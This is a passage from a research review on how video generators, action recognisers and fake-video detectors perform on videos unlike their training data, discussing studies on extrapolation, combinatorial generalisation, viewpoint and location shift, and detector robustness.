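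A ball at constant speed moves the same distance in every frame, so the difficulty of the physics can't explain the failure. The network also doesn't seem to have lacked information about the speed. In the collision task, Kang and colleagues also gave it the balls' starting states as numbers or text. Errors inside the training range barely changed, while errors outside it rose slightly with numbers and considerably with text.

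### Gaps within the range

The team next removed speeds from the middle of the range. Every training set in this experiment had 200,000 videos, so only the coverage varied. One set contained only speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 and from 3.75 to 4.0. When a ball started at a medium speed, the network tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled the training videos. When the team narrowed the gap, the network handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Putting back part of the missing range also helped.

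The training data for collisions left out square blocks from the grid of the two balls' starting speeds. Errors in a missing block were close to those for speeds in the training data when the block lay inside the *convex hull* of the training speeds, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all of them. Errors were large outside the hull.

This suggests that a dataset doesn't need every value if it has values all around the missing ones. But in the constant-speed experiment, the network got the missing medium speeds wrong when the gap was wide, even though they also lay inside the hull, between the slow and fast training speeds.

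The hull is also less reassuring for real video, which varies in many more ways. A video can lie inside the hull only if all its attributes are within the training range. Suppose that for each of 20 independent attributes, such as an object's speed or the camera's height, 95% of requested videos fall within that range. Only 36% would then be within range on all 20.

### Copying the closest example

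*Case-based generalisation* means handling a new input by imitating the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule. Kang and colleagues conclude, partly from an experiment with mirrored videos, that their networks do this outside the training range.

One network was trained on videos of balls moving from left to right at speeds of 2.5 to 4, and another on the same videos plus mirrored copies. The mirrored copies are physically correct, and mirroring is a common way to enlarge a dataset. Both networks were then given opening frames of balls moving at speeds of 1 to 2.5. The first network made the balls too fast but kept them moving to the right. The second sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction immediately after the opening frames.

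According to Kang and colleagues, the network may have matched the slow ball to a mirrored training video. That would explain why reversals appeared only after the mirrored videos were added. But a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so a network that always copied the nearest velocity would never reverse it. The match must depend on something besides velocity, or the copying must be partly random.

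Other experiments tested which attributes a generator uses to match a new input to its training videos. In one, every ball in the training videos was red and every square was blue. When the opening frames showed a red square or a blue ball, the network kept the colour and changed the shape, turning the red square into a red ball and the blue ball into a blue square. This happened in all 1,400 test cases.

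The team tested other pairs of attributes in the same way and found that the networks preserved colour over size, size over speed, and speed over shape. In the 202 tests of colour against size, the ball always kept its colour and changed its size. The order stayed the same when the team replaced the compression network with one from CogVideo, a published generator.

The order probably reflects how many pixels each change affects. Turning a blue ball red changes nearly every pixel in the ball, while turning it into a square changes only the corners. Kang and colleagues tested this explanation with balls and rings, because filling in a ring also changes many pixels. The model no longer always kept the colour and changed the shape. It could turn a red ring into either a red ball or a blue ring, so the order is not a fixed property of video generators.

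The copying was also weaker when the training data had more variety. The tests above used two extreme values of size or speed. When trained on a continuous range of both, the network mostly kept the size and speed shown in the opening frames. Colour still strongly affected speed, acting as a shortcut like the grass in the soccer clips. After training on slow red balls and fast blue ones, a network given a slow blue ball made it much too fast. When all the balls were red, the networks preserved speed and size, so the conflict with colour had caused the error.

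### New combinations of familiar objects

More varied data was much more effective in tests of *combinatorial generalisation*, the ability to handle new combinations of elements that each appeared in training. Kang and colleagues ran these tests in PHYRE, a simulator in which objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, including a jar, a bar and a standing stick, which gives 70 possible sets.

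The researchers reserved ten sets for testing and trained networks on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, with 100,000 videos of each set. Each network received only the first frame. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

| Network parameters | Sets in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar sets | Implausible, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
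| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 89.5 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

This is the study's strongest evidence for scaling, which means using more data and larger models. In the last row, the smaller network produced more than twice as many implausible videos from the same data, so the number of parameters matters too. The six sets in the first row already included every pair of object types, so covering every pair in training was not enough.

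Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the number of videos. Their table alone can't prove this, because the number of videos rose tenfold along with the number of sets. Other results support the conclusion. The network trained on six sets already produced plausible videos for those sets nearly every time, so it had enough videos to learn them. In the experiment with missing speeds, wider coverage helped even when the number of videos stayed the same. Training on a hundred times more videos from the same range of speeds and sizes did not reliably help outside that range.

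A plausible video may still show the wrong outcome. The judges had to give their first impression without a true video for comparison. PSNR, which measures how closely two videos match pixel by pixel (higher is better), was 32.4 on familiar sets and 27.3 on new ones, even after training on 60 sets. Some of that difference comes from details that can't be determined from one frame, such as whether a ball will just fit through a gap.

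The team also looked at how networks combine events. One training set contained videos of two balls colliding and others of a red ball bouncing off a wall. Given two balls about to collide near a wall, the network correctly showed the collision followed by a bounce. When the team left the red ball out of the bouncing videos, the red ball sometimes disappeared after a collision. The team thinks this happened because the network retrieved a similar training case without a red ball.

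### Pretrained generators with unknown training data

Commercial generators train on far more varied video than bouncing shapes, so these results may not apply to them. Kang and colleagues tested one pretrained model, Stable Video Diffusion, after training it further on constant-speed motion. Its error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for their own middle-sized network, so pretraining on internet video did not help. The higher error inside the range suggests that the model was poorly suited to simple shapes, which the team attributes to the large difference between internet video and their scenes.

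In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three openly available generators without further training. They gave each a picture of a simple scene and a prompt specifying a physical condition, such as gravity on the Moon or Jupiter. They tracked the moving object and calculated the gravity from its path. On simulated videos with known gravity, this calculation was almost exact.

None of the generators detectably followed the requested gravity. LTX-Video mostly left the object hanging near its starting position. CogVideoX produced smooth falls, but the strength of gravity depended on the seed. One seed gave about 11.4 m/s² for every request between 5 and 15 m/s², and another gave about 7.1 m/s². Averaging over seeds would hide this difference.

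Khanbayov and Kurban compared two explanations in eight combinations of generator and physical system, and neither predicted the results. The first was simple case-based generalisation, in which a generator would follow the request within its training range and stop at the nearest familiar value beyond it. The second was a single default, such as gravity on Earth. Their measure of the seed's influence clearly supported the seed as the cause in five of the eight combinations.

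The study is weak evidence about extrapolation, because the generators ignored ordinary requests as well as extreme ones. Nearly all real footage comes from Earth, so captioned videos offer few examples of what should change when a prompt asks for different gravity. This could explain why the generators don't respond to the prompt, but not why gravity depends on the seed. The measurements are also limited because the generators were not the newest, the scenes were unusually plain, and 10 of the 18 combinations produced no usable motion. In four of the five cases with enough data to measure a response to the prompt, the results can't rule out a small one.

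Newer generators have similar difficulties in more realistic scenes. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on simulated scenes with household objects, varying gravity, friction and speed. It scored how closely the gravities in the generated videos followed the order of the requested gravities, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The ten models scored between −0.13 and 0.16, while correct simulated videos measured the same way scored 0.77. MiniMax-H3 had the smallest gravity error, but in one video that was meant to show the Moon's gravity (about 1.6 m/s²), objects fell as if gravity were 11.8 m/s².

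Li, Zhang and colleagues also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a book slides into a can, and only the faster book tips the can onto a shelf. PhysAlign, a generator with extra training in physics, left the can on the table at both speeds, even when the prompt described what should happen. With the better of two prompt styles, the best model got both videos right in 42% of the cases that the software could judge.

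Commercial generators do better than most open ones but are far from reliable. *Apple-π* (2026) tested eleven models on 400 mechanics problems, each with a first frame labelled with quantities such as mass and speed. Seedance 2.0 was the best of the five video generators, with an overall score of 0.473 out of 1, and Veo 3.1 scored 0.313. The overall score also covers tasks such as copying the labels and choosing a formula. Seedance scored 0.315 and Veo 0.160 for generating the motion itself.

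Some of the problems combine several laws, such as a ball that rolls down a slope and then flies off the end. Seedance scored 0.389 on these, against 0.450 to 0.510 on the three groups of single-law problems. Veo's score also fell, to 0.235. These lower scores are consistent with weak combinatorial generalisation, but combined problems also give a model more chances to make a mistake. Two of the open generators scored higher on the combined problems than on at least one group of single-law problems.

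*Apple-π* suggests that commercial generators outperform base open models because of large-scale, high-quality training. But the score of Wan 2.2, an open generator, rose from 0.267 to 0.373 after extra training on reasoning videos, passing Veo's. Most of that gain came from reading labels and locating objects, while its score for generating motion rose only from 0.149 to 0.201.

### Fans that turn and curtains that part

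Some errors look like direct copies of what people usually film. In *NavDreamer*, Huang, Gai and colleagues (2026) generated first-person videos from a photograph of a room and used them to plan drone flights. In these videos, an electric fan often started turning, although nothing indicated that it was on, and curtains sometimes parted by themselves. Huang and colleagues suggest that most fans in the training videos were running, so the generators learned to make fans turn.

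Training videos plausibly contain few stopped fans, because people have little reason to film one, and a motion filter may reject the clip if they do. A running fan can also look stopped in a sharp photograph, so a generator trained on few stopped fans would make fans turn too often, as with the skateboarding stunts. But nobody has counted the fans in the training videos, and developers may also have tuned the generators to produce lively scenes.

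The same study has a case with somewhat better evidence, because the kind of training data is known. LVP, a video model trained to plan the movements of robot arms, often kept the camera still when prompted to fly somewhere. It completed 13% of the navigation tasks on average, although its steady pictures scored well for consistency. Huang and colleagues attribute the lack of movement to LVP's training videos, in which the camera moves little, but they did not retrain it on videos with more camera movement to test this explanation. Cosmos 2.5, a general-purpose generator, also completed only 13%, and its pictures often broke up during unusual manoeuvres such as flying through a hoop.

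It is equally difficult to determine why a generator succeeds. Wan 2.6, a commercial generator, scored 0.84 for completing the tasks, which included finding a room suitable for cooking. It may have combined familiar elements in new ways, or its training data may have included many similar flights through buildings.

Yang and colleagues tested three generators of robot videos for optimism bias on about 30 clips each. DreamDojo-2B showed success in 60.0% of the clips in which the robot should have failed, Happy Horse in 37.9% and Wan 2.1 in none. The three differ in design as well as in training data, so these differences are also hard to attribute to the data alone.

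### Adding known videos to a pretrained generator

Researchers can partly get around this secrecy by training a generator further on their own videos and measuring what changes. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this with 72,000 simulated videos of 20 kinds of interaction, in which gravity ranged from 1.62 to 24 m/s². The generator then matched the requested conditions more closely, even for kinds of interaction left out of the added training. The improvement also carried over to real videos. Generators therefore probably fail to follow such requests partly because their training data lacks examples, though some of the gain may come from familiarity with the simulator's scenes.

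The best evidence that pretrained generators can extrapolate comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained six of them further on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each generator received the first frame and the movement of the ceiling, and had to show how the lamp would swing. Before this training, which included no equations of motion, none of the generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 tests.

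The team then tested the generators on new earthquakes, buildings, pendulum lengths and hanging objects, such as a birdcage. Wan 2.2 had an average horizontal error of 18.7 millimetres, less than the width of a pixel. In another test, the team halved, replaced or stopped the shaking midway through the video, which never happened in training. Wan followed 60 of the 63 changes accurately, so it wasn't just replaying training videos.

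Five of the six generators also reproduced an effect that was barely visible in the training videos. A pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, by 7.1% when the angle increases from 10 to 60 degrees. The non-linear part of the motion, which causes this difference, accounted for only 0.74% of the squared displacement in those videos. A generator that copied typical swings would probably miss the difference.

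These results show that video generators can extrapolate, but only a short way beyond their training range. The training pendulums were 0.81 to 1.51 metres long, and the test pendulums were 0.70 to 1.76 metres. Because the time for one swing depends on the square root of the length, the longest test pendulum takes only about 8% longer to swing than the longest in training. Kang and colleagues tested balls up to 50% faster than any in their training data. The lamp generators were also pretrained, and their training covered a single kind of scene. Because of these differences, the two studies don't contradict each other.

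The lamp study also shows that a generator can produce a wrong video even when it has learned the relevant motion. HunyuanVideo-1.5 left the lamp frozen in mid-air when the first frame showed it tilted at 60 degrees. When given two seconds of a real swing ending in that position, it continued the swing correctly. The lamps in the training videos started at rest, so a steeply tilted lamp in the first frame was probably unfamiliar in itself. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that a generator can fail to work out the state of a scene from one picture yet still apply the laws of motion correctly, or the reverse.

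Other evidence for extrapolation is weaker. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) claims that its robot video model has learned how control commands move the arm rather than memorised training sequences. It supports this with example videos of new movements, which can't show how often the model fails.

### Whether scaling removes the problem

OpenAI's 2024 report on its Sora generator described large video models as a path to simulators of the world. Kang and colleagues dispute this, arguing that scaling alone will not make a generator learn universal laws. Their results are compatible with the weaker claim that a larger and more varied dataset leaves fewer requests outside its range. A user who asks for a dog on a skateboard doesn't care whether the generator applied a rule or adapted several similar clips.

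*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) supports the view that coverage is the main problem. It compares the errors of a world model of 350 million parameters with the model's training data, which was 427 hours of video with known actions. The errors were concentrated in situations that the data covered thinly. Collecting new data where such errors occurred allowed the model to be adapted to entirely new environments with as few as 50 recorded attempts.

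The same work reports that signals available while the model is running can predict these errors. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) argues for relying less on a model's own uncertainty, because a generator can be confident far from its training data. In CogVideoX, for example, each seed gave nearly the same wrong gravity every time. The paper instead measures how well the training data supports a planned action, but this requires access to the training data, which users of commercial generators don't have.

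The number of combinations to cover also grows quickly with the number of object types. Kang and colleagues needed 60 of their 70 sets of objects to bring implausible videos down to 10%. A thousand kinds of object would give about 41 billion sets of four, before counting differences in speed, lighting or camera position. NVIDIA's filtered collection has about 200 million clips. No collection can include most combinations, so a generator has to learn from a tiny fraction of them. The drop in implausible videos from 67% to 18% with fewer than half of the sets is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens when the fraction is millions of times smaller.

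None of these studies trained a generator of commercial size from scratch on data with a known gap. Doing so would show whether scale lets a generator handle what its training data lacks, or whether large generators succeed because their training data already includes similar footage.

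## What happens when the place, viewpoint, performer or camera changes

Researchers have tested many action recognisers on videos that differ from the training videos in a chosen way, such as where the action takes place or where the camera is. Accuracy nearly always falls. The cause is often unclear, because a new place usually also brings new people, objects and cameras.

### One network, several kinds of change

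*Uncovering the Hidden Dynamics of Video Self-supervised Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Sarkar, 2023) compares several kinds of change using a single network design. Sarkar trained the network on Kinetics-400 in seven ways, once with action labels and six times with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from videos without labels. Five of the six methods teach the network to produce similar outputs for two clips from the same video. The sixth, v-MAE, teaches it to fill in hidden parts of a clip.

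Sarkar then trained each version further on labelled clips and tested it on ordinary and changed clips. The table shows the range of scores across the seven versions, from his thesis, *Multimodal Learning from Videos* (Sarkar, 2025). Scores are percentages of correct answers, or mean average precision where a clip can have several labels.

| What changed | Test videos | Score on ordinary clips | Score on changed clips |
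|---|---|---|---|
| Usual setting and objects missing or misleading | 10 mimed actions | 92.7–95.2 | 35.3–41.2 |
| Usual setting and objects missing or misleading | 50 mimed actions | 78.1–81.8 | 19.0–26.0 |
| Camera on the performer's head | CharadesEgo | 17.4–21.4 | 13.6–16.1 |
| Surveillance camera, low resolution | TinyVirat-v2 | 43.4–48.6 | 24.2–29.1 |
| Animals instead of people | ActorShift | 92.1–92.9 | 69.6–73.2 |
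| Computer-game characters seen from above | Sims4Action | 76.0–80.0 | 44.3–63.1 |
| A different dataset | HMDB51, after training on UCF101 | 95.5–98.9 | 50.6–59.4 |

Scores fell most on mimed actions, such as playing tennis without a racket or a court. Recognisers also did badly without the usual scenery in the swapped-background tests. On the 50 mimed actions, v-MAE scored 26.0% and no other version scored above 21.1%. Sarkar suggests that v-MAE learns more about how a scene changes over time, whereas matching clips from different moments teaches a network to ignore such changes. A separate test, in which the networks had to distinguish rotations and other movements of toys, supports this. But on the 10 mimed actions, v-MAE only tied for first with two other versions.

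v-SimCLR and v-MoCo, which also train the network to separate clips from different videos, did best with head-mounted cameras and views from above. No training method was best for every kind of change.

The last row of the table overstates the accuracy lost by training on a different dataset, because HMDB51 is harder than UCF101. After training on UCF101, the v-MoCo version scored 98.9% on UCF101 and 55.7% on HMDB51. But it scored only 86.3% on HMDB51 even when trained on it, so the loss from training on UCF101 instead is about 31 points rather than 43.

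### A new place or activity

Ego4D's first-person videos come from nine countries, so researchers can train a model on some places and test it on another. *What Can a Cook in Italy Teach a Mechanic in India?* (Plizzari, Perrett and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARGO1M, a dataset of about a million Ego4D clips labelled with 60 verbs. Each of its ten tests combines an activity and a location that are both new to the model, such as cooking in Japan.

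In *Ego4OOD*, Vaseqi and Clark (2026) report that ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 21.8% on these tests, compared with 11.6% for guessing. CIR, the method that Plizzari and colleagues proposed, and EgoZAR, a 2025 method designed to rely less on familiar rooms, both reached 24.9%. CIR describes each clip as a mixture of clips from other places and activities, which encourages the model to learn what they have in common.

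These scores don't separate the effects of activity and location, because both change in every test. Two of the tests come from India and involve different activities. CIR scored 26.6% on one and 21.0% on the other, but guessing would score 14.4% and 9.1%, so the mix of actions in each test may explain most of the difference. No activity appears in more than one test, so the scores don't isolate the effect of country either. Separating the two effects would require testing a familiar activity in a new country and a new activity in a familiar country.

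Vaseqi and Clark also point out that many ARGO1M labels are ambiguous. An annotator labelled one clip of somebody tearing a sachet as "tear" and a similar clip as "open". A model can therefore be marked wrong for a reasonable answer, wherever the clip was filmed.

Their own benchmark, Ego4OOD, reduces this problem by grouping 203 detailed Ego4D labels into nine broad categories, such as food preparation, gardening and construction. It has 20,096 clips from eight collection sites, which Vaseqi and Clark call domains. Five are in India, Italy, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the UK. The other three are Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and Minnesota in the US, and an office of Facebook Reality Labs (FRL). For each test, a model trains on seven domains and is tested on the eighth.

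Vaseqi and Clark also give each domain a score for covariate shift. They represent every clip as a list of numbers describing its visual content and sort the clips into clusters. They then replace each clip's numbers with those of its cluster's centre and average the results over the domain. This gives one point per domain. If μ is the average distance from a domain's point to the other seven and σ is the standard deviation of those distances, then

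shift score = μ + 2σ

The table compares the scores with the accuracy of CIR and of a simple two-layer network that Vaseqi and Clark propose.

| Domain left out of training | Shift score | CIR | Two-layer network | Training clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 6.78 | 46.4% | 45.8% | 13,440 |
| FRL office | 5.90 | 25.7% | 36.2% | 10,112 |
| Minnesota | 5.55 | 50.3% | 49.5% | 14,208 |
| UK | 5.33 | 63.3% | 65.4% | 14,592 |
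| Saudi Arabia | 5.32 | 77.7% | 53.6% | 12,800 |
| CMU | 5.31 | 51.9% | 52.1% | 13,056 |
| Italy | 5.30 | 52.7% | 52.0% | 14,592 |
| Japan | 5.25 | 77.3% | 77.7% | 15,104 |

Vaseqi and Clark call the score a simple and effective predictor of difficulty. The three domains with the highest scores have the three lowest accuracies for both methods. The rank correlation between score and accuracy is −0.71 for CIR and −0.74 for the two-layer network, which is suggestive but not strong evidence with only eight domains. The score is little help in predicting accuracy on the other five domains. Their scores differ by only 0.08, yet CIR's accuracy on them ranges from 51.9% to 77.7%.

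The score also depends heavily on India. The published means and standard deviations suggest that the other seven domains are all about 6 units from India but less than 1 unit from one another. If so, each of their scores is roughly 0.84 times the domain's distance from India plus 0.16 times its typical distance from the other six. A domain could therefore get a high score for being unlike India even if it closely resembled those six, which supply most of the training data.

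Other differences between the domains may affect accuracy. The model has the fewest clips to train on when the FRL office is left out, and the most when Japan is left out. The Indian footage contains an unusually high share of food preparation. Vaseqi and Clark also don't report how well a model does on a domain that was included in its training. The table therefore shows which domains are hard, but not how much accuracy a model loses because a place is new.

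### A new viewpoint

The strongest evidence about viewpoint comes from *A Large-scale Study of Spatiotemporal Representation Learning with a New Benchmark* (2023), which introduces BEAR, a collection of 18 datasets covering gestures, daily life, sport, instructional tasks and anomalies such as crimes and falls. One of them, InHARD, shows 14 kinds of actions by industrial workers. Each frame shows the same moment from the top, left and right. The researchers separated these views so they could change the camera position while keeping the workers, workplace and actions the same.

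A model trained on the top view scored 30.4% on the right-hand view, compared with 83.6% for a model trained on the right-hand view itself. On the top view, the model trained on the right-hand view scored 24.1%, compared with 85.5% for the model trained on the top view. Changing only the viewpoint lowered the score by more than 50 points in both cases. The left-hand view is less informative, because even a model trained on it scored just 26.0%.

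BEAR also trained a model to distinguish abuse, fighting and shooting in clips taken mostly from action films, then tested it on surveillance footage. It scored 33.3%, the same as random guessing, while a model trained on surveillance footage scored 63.9%. Film violence is staged and usually shot from close up, so the surveillance camera's position can't explain the whole gap. The test also has only about 36 clips.

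The BEAR paper also cites low scores on datasets with unusual viewpoints, such as CharadesEgo, filmed with head-mounted cameras, and UAV-Human, filmed from drones. This evidence is weaker because the models had already trained on clips from those datasets, and because CharadesEgo and UAV-Human have 157 and 155 classes, which makes them difficult from any viewpoint. Models did much better on two datasets with unusual viewpoints but fewer classes. All of the models pretrained with labels scored above 94% on PETRAW, which has 7 classes and is listed in the paper as first-person video of simulated surgery. The best score on MOD20, which has 20 classes and includes drone footage, was 98.3%.

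Sarkar's test with CharadesEgo found a much smaller loss than the InHARD test, with v-MoCo falling from 19.4 to 16.1. The model's score was already low on familiar views, so it had few points to lose. CharadesEgo has 3,083 training videos from each viewpoint, according to *Audio-Adaptive Activity Recognition Across Video Domains* (2022). The third-person clips probably also show more camera positions than footage from a single fixed camera in a factory, which may have made the models less dependent on any one position.

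### A new performer

*Audio-Adaptive Activity Recognition Across Video Domains* also introduced ActorShift, which tests whether a model trained on people can recognise the same activities in animals. The human clips come from Kinetics-700 and show sleeping, watching television, eating, drinking, swimming, running and opening a door. Sarkar's seven versions lost about 20 points on the animals. Animals move differently from people as well as looking different. A dog may open a door with its nose, for example, so a model could recognise the dog but not the action.

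The seven versions differed most on Sims4Action, which shows computer-game characters from above. Self-supervised training with v-SimCLR gave 63.1% and ordinary training with labels gave 44.3%, although the two were only 2 points apart on first-person video. Sarkar concludes that training with labels does especially badly when several things change at once. This may be right, but one dataset is not enough to establish it. Neither test measures differences in accuracy between groups of people, which matter more for most uses.

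### Searching for unusual videos

UCF101-DS instead uses real videos of familiar actions in less common circumstances. In *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023) searched YouTube for actions from UCF101 together with terms such as "at night", "rain" or "costume". They checked the results by hand and kept 4,708 clips from 536 videos, covering 47 actions and 63 kinds of variation.

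In a comparison of two networks trained on UCF101, neither the transformer MViT nor the convolutional network ResNet50 was generally robust to the changes. MViT was more robust to new scenery and partly hidden actions, while ResNet50 was more robust to altered playback speed and performers of different ages.

These comparisons rest on few independent examples. The age category has only 47 clips, and clips from the same video share their setting and performers. One haircut video produced 76 clips, of which MViT recognised 32 and ResNet50 recognised 18. As with Kinetics, the search mostly finds videos whose uploaders mentioned the feature in question.

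### Camera faults, light and weather

Researchers can also isolate a cause by altering existing test clips. Schiappa and colleagues did this with 90 artificial disturbances, including blur, compression and tilted frames. On Kinetics-400, adding visual noise like that from cameras in dim light reduced the accuracy of R3D, a convolutional network, by 29 points on average and that of MViT by 7. Tilting every frame by the same angle lowered their accuracy by 24 and 10 points, respectively. The content of the clips stayed the same, so these losses must come from the disturbances.

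Robustness to artificial disturbances does not always carry over to real changes. When Schiappa and colleagues trained the networks on disturbed clips, ResNet50 improved on UCF101-DS but MViT got considerably worse.

He, Boo and Yoon (2026), in *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, ran a similar test on video-language models, including some designed to reason in writing before answering. Their benchmark, PVRBench, artificially adds weather, lighting changes, obstructions or camera movement to more than 9,000 indoor and outdoor videos from existing benchmarks. Despite the paper's title, it does not sample new places. Adding fog to a clip filmed on a clear day makes objects harder to see, but it doesn't change how people drive or what they wear.

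| Model | Undisturbed videos | Disturbed videos |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 62% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 57% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 51% | 33% |

Obstructions reduced every tested model's accuracy more than the other disturbances did. The tested models included GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, which are no longer current, so newer models may lose less accuracy.

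He and colleagues also trained several models on disturbed versions of existing clips, rewarding them for giving consistent answers to the clean and disturbed versions. This raised the smaller Qwen2.5-VL's score from 33% to 47% on disturbed videos and from 51% to 53% on undisturbed ones. Another model, trained on only two kinds of disturbance, did almost as well on the kinds left out of its training. Developers can therefore make models more robust to some poor viewing conditions without filming new clips. Whether the improvement extends to real fog or darkness is untested.

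### Other differences between training and test videos

Datasets often differ in several ways at once. *How Severe is Benchmark-Sensitivity in Video Self-Supervised Learning?* (Thoker, 2022) compared seven datasets with Kinetics-400 on labels, viewpoint, setting, action length and reliance on information over time. UCF101 was very similar to Kinetics-400, but EPIC-Kitchens-100, Charades and Something-Something V2 were not. Compared with Kinetics, EPIC-Kitchens uses a head-mounted camera and has a narrower range of settings and more finely divided actions. The accuracy that a recogniser trained on Kinetics loses on EPIC-Kitchens therefore can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

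Classes with the same name may also cover different actions. The BEAR researchers merged the labels of two datasets of household activities, Toyota Smarthome and MPII Cooking, into six shared categories. Models trained on one dataset and tested on the other scored 5.3% and 7.4%, while random guessing would give about 17%. The researchers attribute these scores to the change of viewpoint, but an unfamiliar viewpoint alone would probably lower accuracy only to about chance. Differences in the actions each merged category covers could explain the lower scores, as could one dataset consisting mostly of a category that is rare in the other.

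Pretraining can hide part of the loss. UCF101-DS and Kinetics-400 both come from YouTube, so a model pretrained on Kinetics may already have seen some of the test videos, or others from the same channels. The training data of commercial models such as GPT-4o is secret, so outsiders cannot rule out that it includes videos from PVRBench's sources. Sarkar's comparison is less exposed to this problem because he pretrained all seven versions on known data and chose changed test sets that did not overlap with it.

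### Collecting from more places and viewpoints

The obvious remedy is to collect training videos from more places and viewpoints, as the BEAR paper recommends. For models that will work with first-person video, the paper suggests Ego4D as an alternative to Kinetics-400 for pretraining. These recommendations are plausible, but the paper does not test them and leaves building better training data to future work.

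The clearest measured gains come from collecting videos in the conditions where the model will be used. In the InHARD test, training on labelled clips from the right-hand view gave 83.6% accuracy on that view, compared with 30.4% from training on the top view. Unlabelled clips from the right-hand view helped much less. The better of two methods that use them to adapt a model raised accuracy from 30.4% to 41.8%, about a fifth of the gain from labelled clips. In both cases the model had trained on clips from the view it was tested on, so these gains don't show whether it would do better from other camera positions.

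The best evidence on new scenery is still the experiment by Duan and colleagues, in which adding web images of rare scenes helped much more than adding the same number of images of common ones. It varied the type of scene, but did not test whether data from some countries improves accuracy in others.

More data can also help a model on familiar videos without helping it as much on others. Schiappa and colleagues compared networks trained only on UCF101 with networks first trained on the larger Kinetics-400. The extra training reduced the average loss that camera disturbances caused in MViT from 31 points to 10, but it increased the loss that visual noise caused in X3D, a small convolutional network, from 33 points to 57. Kinetics-400 is also more varied than UCF101, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of size.

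Ego4OOD comes closest to testing whether varied data collection helps in unseen places. Its models trained on seven domains, but CIR reached only 46.4% in India and 25.7% in the FRL office, so seven domains were not enough for reliable results everywhere. Vaseqi and Clark did not train comparable models on fewer domains, so we can't tell from their results how much the variety helped.

Researchers could answer that question with the same data by training models on the same number of clips, drawn from one, three or seven domains with the same mix of activities, and testing them all on the eighth. If accuracy rose with the number of domains, variety would be the likely cause. A model trained on clips from the eighth domain would show how much room for improvement remained. Without such results, a developer who knows where a model will be used has better evidence for filming there than for filming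 in many other places.

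## Where these errors harm people

A video model's error harms somebody when a person or a machine acts on it. To attribute that harm to selection bias, one has to trace the harm to the error, and the error to videos missing from the model's training data. Researchers have documented parts of this chain for programs that identify fake videos, measure heart rate from a person's face or detect pedestrians.

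### Detecting fake videos

A fake-video detector learns from fakes already collected, so its training data can't include the output of generators released later. Many detectors also train only on videos with altered faces.

*CoCoVideo* built a training set from about 13,000 real videos and 13,000 fakes made by 13 commercial generators released between December 2024 and September 2025. Each fake has the same first frame and text description as one of the real videos, so a detector can't succeed by learning that fakes show different subjects. The paper trained four detectors on this set, including its own, CoCoDetect, and tested them on five other collections. The table gives the share of videos that each detector classified correctly.

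| Test videos | CoCoDetect | DeMamba | 3D ResNeXt | VideoMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoVideo | 90.7% | 82.6% | 80.5% | 79.6% |
| GVD (fakes only) | 71.5% | 24.1% | 45.2% | 46.4% |
| GVF (fakes only) | 74.6% | 26.9% | 33.8% | 29.7% |
| GenVideo | 57.0% | 48.2% | 35.2% | 27.2% |
| GenVidBench | 64.8% | 32.6% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| GenBuster | 64.8% | 67.4% | 35.8% | 68.2% |

DeMamba missed about three-quarters of the fakes in GVD and GVF. These fakes weren't unusually sophisticated. The newest generator in each of the five collections dates from between January 2024 and January 2025, and CoCoVideo describes such collections as less realistic than its own. The detectors seem to have learned the traces that particular generators leave, and older generators don't necessarily leave the same ones.

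Besides unfamiliar generators, video length may be one reason CoCoDetect missed most of the fakes in GenVideo. Most of these fakes are very short, and CoCoDetect needs 16 frames, so it has to repeat the last frame to fill the gap.

*FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) found a similar divide between kinds of video when it tested eight detectors. It measured their AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. Guessing gives 50%. Some detectors scored above 90% on particular datasets. But those specialised in faces did much worse on general video, and those that did well on general video scored only about 50% on faces.

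The fakes in research collections may also differ from the ones people encounter online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 45 hours of video that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, on social media or through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. A team of seven labelled the videos by tracing their sources and looking for signs of manipulation. The researchers then tested three openly available detectors, trained them further on 60% of the new collection and tested them again on the rest. The table shows the detectors' AUC on a scale from 0 to 1.

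| Detector | Original test data | Circulating videos | Circulating videos, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

AUC falls by an average of about 41% from the first column to the second. The paper's abstract gives 50%, and *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) repeats that detectors lose roughly half their AUC. The best of six commercial video detectors classified 78% of the circulating videos correctly.

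Part of the drop reflects the difficulty of the test. People often submitted videos that they couldn't judge themselves, so both the fakes and the real videos are probably harder than average. But the kinds of fake missing from the training data also mattered. Before the further training, GenConViT and FTCN were 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion generators such as Sora, and afterwards the gap was 5.4%.

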